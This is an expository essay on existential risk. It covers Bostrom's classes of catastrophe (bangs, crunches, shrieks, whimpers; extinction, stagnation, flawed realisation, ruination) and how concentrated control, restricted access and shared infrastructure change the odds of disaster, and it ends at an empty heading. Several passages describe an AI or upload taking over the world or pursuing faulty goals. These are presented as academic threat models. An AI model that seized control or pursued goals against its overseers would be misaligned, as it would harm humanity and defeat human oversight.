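# Types of existential risk and the effect of centralised technology on the chance of catastrophe

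## Existential risk, global catastrophe and three kinds of centralisation

An existential risk is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will die out or suffer a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in the early 2000s, and researchers now apply it to asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, badly designed artificial intelligence and a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Most of these dangers come from technology, so writers disagree about who should control it. Some think the world is safer if a few bodies control the most dangerous technologies, while others consider that concentration a danger in itself. The two sides often have different disasters in mind, and they do not always mean the same thing by "centralised".

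### Scope and severity

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of those people would fare. Bostrom later renamed intensity "severity". His first grid had six boxes, and he put an example in every box except the last.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
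| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Bostrom calls a harm "terminal" if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples the life they could have had. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. An existential risk threatens terminal harm to humankind and its successors.

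In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added time to the grid. Beyond "global" risks he placed "trans-generational" ones, which affect humanity for many generations, and "pan-generational" ones, which affect all or almost all future generations. Severity now ranged from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are those with at least pan-generational scope and at least crushing severity. A plague that killed half of everyone alive would be global and, for its victims, crushing, but it would not be an existential risk if later generations could rebuild.

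Under Bostrom's definition, extinction counts only if it is *premature*. If humanity lasts until the universe can no longer support it, having realised a good part of its potential, he calls that a success. He refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* because descendants who had changed too much to belong to our species might still have everything we value. The definition also concerns the loss of potential for *desirable* development, so in some cases people who agree on every fact about a future could still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

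According to Bostrom, much of that potential depends on technological maturity, by which he means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. His classes of existential risk differ in whether humanity reaches that point and in what condition.

### Catastrophes with and without recovery

A global catastrophe is very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity can recover from it. There is no agreed threshold. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, suggested roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review. A definition that the United States Congress passed into law in 2022, in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, gives no number. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global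 scale. The same law limits "existential risk" to human extinction, whereas Bostrom's broader usage would also cover a permanent world tyranny. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* lists the difference between existential and global catastrophic risks among the distinctions that people often overlook. The difference matters for centralisation because a policy may make large disasters rarer while making an irreversible one more likely.

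Bostrom thinks humanity could eventually recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons, or even from a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, so he does not class either as existential. He adds that such events could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted peoples. He also judges that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, though an all-out war between the Cold War superpowers might have been.

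The usual argument for why recovery matters so much comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see a larger gap between peace and the first war, but he considered the gap between the two wars far larger, because survivors could continue a history that has barely begun. Bostrom calculates that about 10¹⁶ human lives lie ahead if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century.

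That argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up. Not everyone accepts this. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that on some "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people, it is less clear how bad extinction would be. She argues that people who hold such views may still find the broader concept of existential catastrophe useful, since they are likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as bad enough to count as one. Her other examples that don't involve extinction are a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

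It is hard to say whether a loss is permanent when recovery is unlikely but possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If only permanent losses count, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe if humanity later escapes, yet it is the kind of event we want the term to cover. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose the regime leaves a 5% chance of escape and life under it is worth almost nothing. The takeover then destroys about 95% of the expected value of the future, so it is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. If the last hope of escape disappears instead,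 that is a second existential catastrophe.

This seems to us the better way to think about regimes, because nobody living through a takeover could wait to see whether it was permanent. Greaves makes the related point that an observer shortly after such a takeover could not know this for certain. For extinction, the two definitions rarely lead to different conclusions.

### What "probability" means here

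No one can count how often civilisations like ours have ended, so the probabilities in this literature are mostly not frequencies. Bostrom means by the probability of a risk roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. His illustration is an empty cave. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters to your decision, whatever is in fact inside. Before the first atomic test in 1945 some of the physicists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have done so. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because at the time there was some reasonable chance of disaster as far as anybody knew. (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, by contrast, have objective probabilities in mind.)

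Very small calculated risks therefore deserve suspicion. Suppose a scientific analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

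Published estimates of total existential risk are high by comparison and rest heavily on judgement. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. By 2013 he described totals of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the matter, and cited an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on various catastrophic risks, in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. We would not rely on any of these numbers. For the dispute over centralisation, we need to know whether a change raises or lowers the risk, and we can sometimes work that out without knowing how high the risk is.

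### Control, access and infrastructure

People use "centralised" for at least three arrangements. Under centralised control, few people or bodies decide how a technology is developed or used. Under restricted access, few people or bodies can use it. With shared infrastructure, many users depend on the same supplier, site, network or piece of software.

The most extreme form of centralised control is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could contain a great variety of independent people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom argues that every singleton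 would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

A technology can be centralised in one of these three ways without being centralised in the others. For example, a company might train a language model and publish its weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, while most people use the model through one cloud provider. Access is open, since anyone may download the weights. Control is mixed, because one company decided how to train the original but anyone with enough skill and hardware can alter a copy. The infrastructure is highly centralised, so an outage at the provider would cut off most users at once, and a fault in its software could reach all of them. But the provider could not stop a determined wrongdoer from running a copy elsewhere. The arrangement could therefore be both too open to prevent misuse and too concentrated to be safe from a general breakdown.

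The real market is more complicated than the example. Language models reach their users predominantly through the cloud, according to Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*. But popular open models tend to have many hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined 29 providers visible to one routing service in late 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They use the phrase "concentration risk" only for heavily used models with few providers.

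Leaving the cloud does not end the dependence on shared suppliers either. Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run models on their own machines. Several popular applications rely on it. In February 2026, its founding team joined Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Users who had left the cloud providers now depended on one company for both the models and the core maintenance of the program that runs them.

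Permission to use something is also different from the means to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) gives the example of an open-weight model that needs so much computing power that many researchers cannot run it. People can also get the means without permission, so a rule that restricts access reduces the number of users only if it holds. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts that when Meta limited the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody leaked them within about a week.

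Seger and colleagues distinguish wide use of AI from shared governance of it, and show that the two can conflict. A public that had a real say over AI might vote to restrict some systems. Their example is a drug-discovery tool that could also design toxins. The public might share control of the tool but let only a designated user run it on everyone's behalf, and the medicines could still go to anyone who needed them.

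The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise distinguishes two effects of a concentrated AI market, one on control and one on infrastructure. A few large companies gain a great deal of power over how AI develops, and critical sectors such as finance and healthcare become vulnerable together if they all rely on a model that turns out to have a fault. Breaking up the companies would not fix the second problem if their successors all built on the same model.

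The distinction has a precedent in software. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished between how many computers a system has, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the system behaves as a single object. He regarded the three as largely independent. The Foundation for Economic Education reprinted his essay as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*.

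### Any failure, or all of them

Much of the disagreement depends on a short probability calculation. Suppose *n* holders have some dangerous technology, or *n* sites keep something that civilisation needs. Each fails in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. A failure might be a laboratory leak, a deliberate attack or the loss of a seed store.

Each holder gets through the year with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, since independent probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one fails is whatever remains:

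1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that every one of them fails is simply:

*p*ⁿ

With ten sites and a 1% chance of failure at each, the results are very far apart.

| Event within one year | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| At least one site fails | 1% | about 9.6% |
| Every site fails | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |

Having fewer holders therefore lowers the risk of disaster when a single failure is enough to cause it, but raises the risk when every holder would have to fail. Going from ten sites to one cuts the first risk by a factor of almost ten and raises the second from practically zero to one in a hundred.

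Bostrom gives an example of each. He imagines a discovery that gives many individuals the power to cause mass destruction, with no effective defence and no way to keep it from them. In a large enough population, somebody will use it. By the formula, if a million people hold such a weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it, the chance that at least one does so within the year is about 63%. In his opposite example, humanity is spread across many self-sustaining space colonies, so no disaster confined to a single planet can kill everyone, and each additional colony makes extinction less likely.

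The chance of catastrophe grows with time just as it does with the number of holders. The British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change used a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, which Bostrom notes amounts to 9.5% over a century. The any-failure formula gives this figure when a hundred years replace the *n* sites.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is the chance that all ten sites fail in the same year, and it describes the danger only if people repair each failed site before the others fail. Without any repair, a single site has about a 63% chance of failing within a century, and the chance that all ten fail in that time is about 1%. Spare copies therefore protect a civilisation much better if it can rebuild them.

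The formulas also assume that *p* stays the same when *n* changes, and there is little reason to expect that. One well-guarded laboratory may be safer than each of ten ordinary ones. Ten sites would match a single site with a 1% annual risk only if each had an annual risk of about 0.1%. But a sole holder with no rival to check it might behave worse than any of ten would have. Failures may also not be independent. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a flaw or dependency. Even a one-in-a-million annual chance of a fault common to all ten sites would be a hundred trillion times larger than the 10⁻²⁰ calculated by assuming independence.

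Each kind of centralisation changes a different *n*. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could start a disaster. Centralising control reduces the number of separate decisions that would all have to go wrong to commit the whole world to a bad course. Sharing infrastructure keeps the number of users the same but reduces the number of parts that can fail independently.

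## Bostrom's classes of existential risk and the scenarios in them

Bostrom classified existential risks in 2002 and again in 2013. Both times he sorted them by their outcome for humanity, so one cause can appear in several classes. A nuclear war belongs to one class if it kills everyone and to another if the survivors never rebuild. Sorting by outcome suits the dispute over centralisation because a world government, for example, would make some outcomes less likely and others more likely.

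### The 2002 scheme

The names of the first four classes come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", where the world ends with a whimper, and partly from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Three of the definitions depend on "posthumanity", by which Bostrom means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater intellectual and physical powers than people have now.

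In a *bang*, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a *crunch*, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises but slowly and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a tiny degree.

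Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly from the most to the least likely to cause extinction. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than as a firm claim.

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("grey goo")
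7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom writes that mature nanotechnology would allow people to build bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. Such robots could eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sunlight, and one malicious person might be enough to release them. He put this danger first because the weapon seemed considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. The technology would also be hard to police because, unlike nuclear weapons, it does not need rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories.

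Even if a defence arrived in time to stop a lone attacker from ending the world with nanotechnology, two rival states could still do so. Each might gain by building more weapons ("arms race instability") and, in a crisis, by striking first ("crisis instability").

Bostrom worried less about accidents than about malice. Engineers could make the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He added that military use might weaken such precautions, as it has with nuclear technology. Countries could have used that technology only for power stations, but some built arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert.

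He was less sure that nuclear war would kill everyone. He kept it on the list because nobody could be certain that some people would survive, the effects on the climate were poorly understood, and later arms races might produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. Survivors reduced to stone-age conditions might also be no hardier than other animal species. Seven years later he seems to have thought extinction less likely. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) suggests all-out war between Russia and the United States as an example of a global catastrophe that would probably not cause extinction. He thought the same might be true of a disease that killed everyone it infected, because some groups could quarantine themselves in time even if 95% of humanity died.

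The simulation scenario rests on Bostrom's own argument. Future civilisations may have enough computing power to run a great many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. If they do, most minds like ours are simulated, so we should take seriously the possibility that ours are too, and whoever runs the simulation could switch it off. Bostrom knew some readers would find this frivolous beside nuclear war, but thought it dishonest to leave the scenario out unless somebody refuted the argument.

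A superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds, could kill everyone because its makers gave it the wrong goal. In Bostrom's example, people ask one to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its makers mistakenly treated a subgoal as the final goal.

Bostrom illustrated the risk of engineered disease with a recent case. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox strain with 100% mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice. They soon published the work openly, and Bostrom found it hard to see how open biotechnology programmes could contain such information, however dangerous it was.

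Bostrom ranked the catch-all category above every natural hazard on the list, so he thought a danger nobody had yet imagined was more likely to kill us than an asteroid or a natural plague. An asteroid would probably need to be more than one kilometre across to cause human extinction, and perhaps three to ten. By his figures, an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century, and many of those impacts would leave survivors. He left out supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae and the loss of biodiversity because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity.

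#### Crunches

The first crunch on Bostrom's list is resource depletion or ecological destruction. If some other disaster destroyed modern technology, survivors might not be able to rebuild it because their ancestors had already used the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Good records of past technology would make recovery easier.

Bostrom's next scenario is a misguided world government, or some other stable social order, that stops technological progress. He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that dominates the world and uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is his literary example. A world government may not be necessary, since progress has stalled for long periods in many places without one.

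His third crunch is "dysgenic" pressure, the fear that humanity will become less intelligent because people of high intellectual achievement have fewer children. He gave it little weight because IQ scores had risen dramatically during the twentieth century, parents might soon be able to choose genes for their children, and natural selection in humans works too slowly to matter before other changes overtake it. The list ends with technological arrest, in which the step to posthumanity proves too difficult, and another catch-all.

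Bostrom judged a crunch much less probable than a bang and thought the possibility should not dominate people's thinking. He wrote that crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

#### Shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom named three shrieks, again in order. The first is a takeover by an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. An upload could run faster than a brain and improve its own design, and the improved version would be better at making further improvements. If this happened suddenly, one upload might reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at roughly the human level, and then stop others from uploading. The second is a takeover by a superintelligence that carries out the faulty goals it was given. The third is a repressive totalitarian world regime, which a small group might establish by controlling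 the first superintelligence and choosing its goals.

In each of these scenarios, a single agent imposes its preferences on the whole world. All the shrieks Bostrom could specify are therefore cases of extreme centralised control, and he gave the class a substantial probability.

His main whimper has the opposite cause, which is competition that no central authority restrains. Beings that spend resources on anything we value lose out to beings that do not. He thought this should weigh heavily in long-term strategy, since choices made fairly soon might commit humanity to a course that nobody could reverse. The other named whimper is conquest by aliens with better technology. He counted it as a whimper because by then our civilisation would cover so much of space that conquering it would take a long time. He wrote that future generations can deal with it, since nothing we do now would help.

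### How likely he thought it all was

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the total risk. The direct way is to give each scenario a probability and add up the probabilities. The indirect way is to look for general facts about the world that limit what the total could be.

One such fact is that we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of us, most civilisations at our stage may destroy themselves. But it could just as well be behind us, in the origin of life or of sexual reproduction, so Bostrom thought we could learn little from the argument for now. Traces of life that evolved independently on another planet would be bad news, because they would suggest that the early steps are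 easy.

Bostrom also warned against taking comfort from humanity's long survival. Even if life on nearly all planets like ours died out before intelligence evolved, any observers would still find themselves on one of the exceptions. He warned too of what he called good-story bias. Films and novels make some disasters feel familiar, but a sudden extinction without warning or heroes makes a poor film, so people may think it less likely than it is.

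Bostrom did not calculate his 25% from any of this. He called it a subjective opinion and a lower limit, and said that the best estimate might be considerably higher. In 2009 he added that it had no time limit, which makes it hard to compare with the totals of 10–20% for this century that he called typical in 2013. At a steady 10% per century, the cumulative risk would pass 25% in the third century, and at 20% in the second, so the later figures are not more optimistic. The risk might not stay steady, however. Bostrom mentions the view that the next few centuries are a critical phase, and that a civilisation that survives them could last extremely long.

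Bostrom cited other authors' estimates alongside his own. The philosopher John Leslie had put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30%, and according to Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom pointed out that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it, so the published figures may well be too high.

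### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Bostrom's 2009 essay, which comes between the two schemes, sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. It also broadens "posthumanity" to mean a level of technological or economic development that radically changes human life, whether or not anyone has altered human bodies.

Bostrom found it difficult to explain why humanity should stop for ever below that level. The laws of physics do not appear to forbid going further. Technical difficulty would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and a long series of manageable steps would only delay progress. The remaining explanation is that people decide to stop. Somebody would have to create enough opposition to new technology to overcome the present momentum, prevent every country and underground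 movement from continuing research, and keep the ban in force for tens of thousands of years or more.

The definition also had a problem. A regime might need worldwide surveillance or mind control to enforce such a decision, and Bostrom wondered whether a society remade by those methods would already be posthuman. If so, the 2002 definitions would move the regime from the crunches to the shrieks because of the tools it used, not because of anything it prevented.

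Technological maturity is a clearer boundary. A civilisation that watches everyone all the time is still far from the feasible maximum of productivity and control over nature. Bostrom's examples of mature capabilities are self-replicating probes that settle other star systems, thorough control over human biology, and computers powerful enough to run emulated brains and superintelligent minds. A civilisation counts as mature if it could quickly develop and deploy these capabilities, whether or not it chooses to.

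Bostrom gave technological maturity so much weight for two reasons. Mature technology would get far more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and would bring far more of both within reach. Reaching maturity safely would also leave fewer dangerous technologies to discover. Giving up technology would therefore not remove existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he directed, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. The page supports stopping or delaying particular technologies, such as biological weapons, but warns that trying to halt progress in general would probably fail and could raise the total risk by causing conflict.

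Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay safe for a long time on the launch pad or in space, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. If it hovered to save fuel, it would stay up a little longer and then crash. On this view, a policy that makes the world's present state more stable may still be bad if it prevents humanity from advancing further.

### The 2013 scheme

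The 2013 scheme classifies any future by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and, if so, in what condition. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity in a dismal state that nobody can put right. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects, but something later ruins them permanently.

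**Human extinction.** Bostrom counts every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some moral theories would regard as fairly harmless. He does not think we should be reassured by the possibility that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after us, because many disasters that killed all humans would also kill the great apes, and a new species might care about nothing that we have reason to value. Most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction, and he introduced the other three classes partly to correct that.

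**Permanent stagnation** has three subclasses. In *unrecovered collapse*, humanity loses much of its present technology and economy and never gets them back. In *plateauing*, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers.

An unrecovered collapse needs an explanation, since people would probably rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war. Bostrom suggests that the disaster might destroy some resource essential to recovery, or that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly. He also suggests, more relevantly to the question of access, that somebody might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation. If that knowledge were impossible to eradicate, each new civilisation would be as vulnerable as the last.

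Recurrent collapse is even harder to explain. Its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy global civilisation every time but too weak to kill everyone, and later civilisations would have to be unable to prevent it with what they learned from earlier ones. Even then, the cycle would be unlikely to last. If each round had a 10% chance of ending the pattern, because humanity either reached maturity or collapsed permanently, the chance of the pattern surviving 50 rounds would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. It could go on indefinitely only if the chance of ending shrank quickly from one round to the next. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it would have a 50% chance of never ending. A literally endless cycle is impossible for other reasons, and Bostrom says in a note that he means a very long series of cycles that ends in extinction.

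In *unconsummated realisation*, a form of **flawed realisation**, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's main example is a future in which machines replace biological minds and have no conscious experience. That civilisation would be enormously rich and capable, but nobody would exist to enjoy it. The machines might instead be conscious but much less happy than they could have been, or happy but without something else essential to a good future.

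In *ephemeral realisation*, humanity uses its mature technology well at first, but the way it reached maturity dooms the good state to decay. Humanity might have split into rival factions after missing its last and best chance to form a singleton. War between major powers, harmful economic and evolutionary competition among machines, or a race to settle space could then waste what it had. Bostrom thought the wars were unlikely to go on for ever, because a treaty or a conquest would probably end them.

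Bostrom included **subsequent ruination** for completeness. The main danger might be hostile extraterrestrials or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it. Otherwise he thought the risk might be extremely low, since a mature civilisation would have superintelligent advice and the means to act on it. He added that if only a singleton can avoid decay, any civilisation that had avoided flawed realisation could also solve its coordination problems. The class still matters for calculating what is at stake today, because preventing extinction now is worth less if ruin is likely to follow later.

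The definitions of extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, but those of flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about what is valuable. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty of that judgement by imagining a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, humanity could choose a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismally flawed.

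### Matching the old classes to the new

The table matches the two schemes by comparing their definitions and examples.

| 2002 class | Scenario | 2013 class | 2013 subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | A nuclear war, engineered virus or asteroid kills everyone | Human extinction | none |
| Crunch | Survivors lack the resources to rebuild | Permanent stagnation | Unrecovered collapse |
| Crunch | A world government blocks progress, or technology proves too difficult | Permanent stagnation | Plateauing |
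| Not listed | Civilisation collapses and recovers again and again | Permanent stagnation | Recurrent collapse |
| Shriek | An upload, a flawed superintelligence or a repressive regime controls a posthuman world | Flawed realisation | Unconsummated realisation |
| Whimper | Competition wears away what we value | Flawed realisation | Ephemeral realisation |
| Whimper | Aliens conquer an advanced civilisation | Subsequent ruination | none |

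The 2002 and 2013 classes match most closely for crunches and shrieks and least closely for whimpers. In 2002, the evolutionary and alien scenarios were both whimpers because both were slow. The 2013 classes separate them by whether the causes of ruin are already present when humanity reaches technological maturity. Competition among rival factions is such a cause, so the evolutionary scenario falls under ephemeral realisation, while the scenario of hostile aliens falls under subsequent ruination.

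Bostrom (2013) placed part of the evolutionary whimper under unconsummated realisation. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had described two bad outcomes of unrestrained competition. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until nothing conscious is left. In the other, workers remain conscious but do only repetitive drudgery, because beings that spend time on love, games or art lose out. The 2013 example is a wealthy future without consciousness, for which Bostrom cited the 2004 paper. The class seems to depend on whether things go well at first. The realisation is ephemeral if conscious life flourishes at maturity and competition later destroys it, and unconsummated if conscious life has already gone by then.

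Not every bang in Bostrom's 2002 classification counts as human extinction in his 2013 one. A bang can happen at any time, while the 2013 class covers only extinction before technological maturity. If we live in a simulation and its creators shut it down after our civilisation had reached maturity with good prospects, the event would be a bang in the 2002 classification but subsequent ruination in the 2013 one.

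The superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator is the hardest scenario to classify. Bostrom originally listed it as a bang, but his 2013 definition of humanity covers all Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The machine would probably qualify, and it would be technologically mature. Read literally, the 2013 definitions therefore make this scenario a flawed realisation, even though every human being is dead. Published estimates of "extinction risk from AI" may or may not count such a case, so adding them up requires checking whether each one does.

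Bostrom himself places superintelligence in several classes. It is a bang if it destroys humanity, and a shriek if it takes over and builds a posthuman world around the wrong goals. In a note, he says he would also call it a shriek if a superintelligence held humanity back indefinitely, unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. He also lists a repressive world government as a crunch if it prevents a posthuman world and as a shriek if it rules one.

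### One world regime, three outcomes

Much depends on timing if one government takes control of the whole world, bans all new technology and enforces the ban through constant surveillance.

If new technology is banned before technological maturity and the ban lasts forever, the result is permanent stagnation by plateauing, which Bostrom's older terms call a crunch. The classification doesn't depend on whether people are miserable. Even a contented population that could never reach maturity would have suffered an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, though many people would dispute calling it a catastrophe.

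However, "for ever" is a hard condition to meet. If the ban has a 1% chance of breaking down in any century, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 100,000. Bostrom thought a plateau was more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system could in principle prevent change. A later section discusses why such a regime might last.

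The ban might also save lives, since it could keep people from developing the weapons behind several of the bangs. The regime would then have reduced the risk of extinction at the expense of causing stagnation. Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened, but nobody setting up such a regime could be certain of that.

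Suppose the regime is already in power when humanity reaches maturity. There would be little new technology left to ban, so the harm would come from what the rulers stopped people doing with the technology they had. If they permanently prevented most of the good it made possible, this would be an unconsummated realisation, formerly called a shriek. Bostrom gives an extreme case that he expects nearly everyone to recognise, in which a small population lives wretchedly in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. A milder regime that let people live long and happy lives might not count at all. If the regime instead seized power long after maturity, in a civilisation that had excellent prospects until then, the class would be subsequent ruination.

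In the third version the regime falls after fifty years, and humanity goes on to reach maturity in good condition. This is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and Bostrom includes an "ephemeral global tyranny" among the disasters that fall short of existential risk. Fifty years is very short on his timescale. A mature civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief". By the same standard, a tyranny of 10,000 years would not be existential if humanity recovered fully, though some 400 generations would have lived and died under it.

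That conclusion depends on giving future lives their full weight. In 2002 Bostrom considered, without settling the moral question, what would follow if a desirable future had to include as many as possible of the people now alive. He said that even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would then count as a shriek, because without a breakthrough in extending life or preserving the dying, it would come too late for most of them. On that view, a fifty-year ban could be an existential catastrophe for much the same reason.

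The regime could fall in a nuclear war, which would count as human extinction if it killed everyone, or as unrecovered collapse if there were survivors who never rebuilt. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, so the takeover itself could count as one however the regime ended. Greaves points out that the choice of definition matters less for prevention. Even if a takeover counts as a catastrophe only when it actually destroys most of the future's value, a takeover with a high chance of doing so is an existential risk beforehand, and making the takeover less likely reduces that risk.

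## Objections to the scheme, and classifications by cause

Bostrom classifies catastrophes by the state in which they leave humanity. Some critics object to the values behind this classification. Others complain that a list of end states gives little help in preventing them, so several groups of researchers have classified catastrophes by how they start and spread. Their schemes are better suited to showing the effects of centralisation, which often acts on only one stage of a disaster.

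### Disagreement about what counts as a good future

Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination both depend on a judgement of value, so Bostrom proposes treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effect, and we do not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. If we are sure the loss would not be good and think it might be bad, we have a reason to prevent it. Likewise, he counts a future as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if nothing would in fact be wrong with it.

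The biodiversity example is easy because it assumes that the loss could not be good. Many disputed futures don't allow that assumption. Some people would regard a permanent ban on altering human biology as a catastrophe, and others as a lucky escape. On Bostrom's reasoning, both the ban and its absence might count as existential risks, which would not help anyone choose between them.

His other answer is that if we may be confused about what is valuable, we should preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns. He wants future people to have better judgement, better global coordination and more powerful technology than we have, and to get there without their values being corrupted. He adds that the shortest path to that state may not be the best one.

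Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can keep options open without taking sides. (Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge.) The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that we need some idea of humanity's potential before we can say what threatens it. We would also have to decide which options are worth keeping, since presumably nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia. And the steps towards safety would favour some values over others, as governments found in the much smaller crisis of COVID-19.

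They accept that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that most people would probably agree that extinction should be avoided. But people agree much less about what we should give up to prevent it. They cite the vulnerable world hypothesis as an example. This is Bostrom's claim that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Readers disagree about whether the surveillance he discusses is appealing or appalling, and an authoritarian state might take it over.

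### Technology as the measure of success

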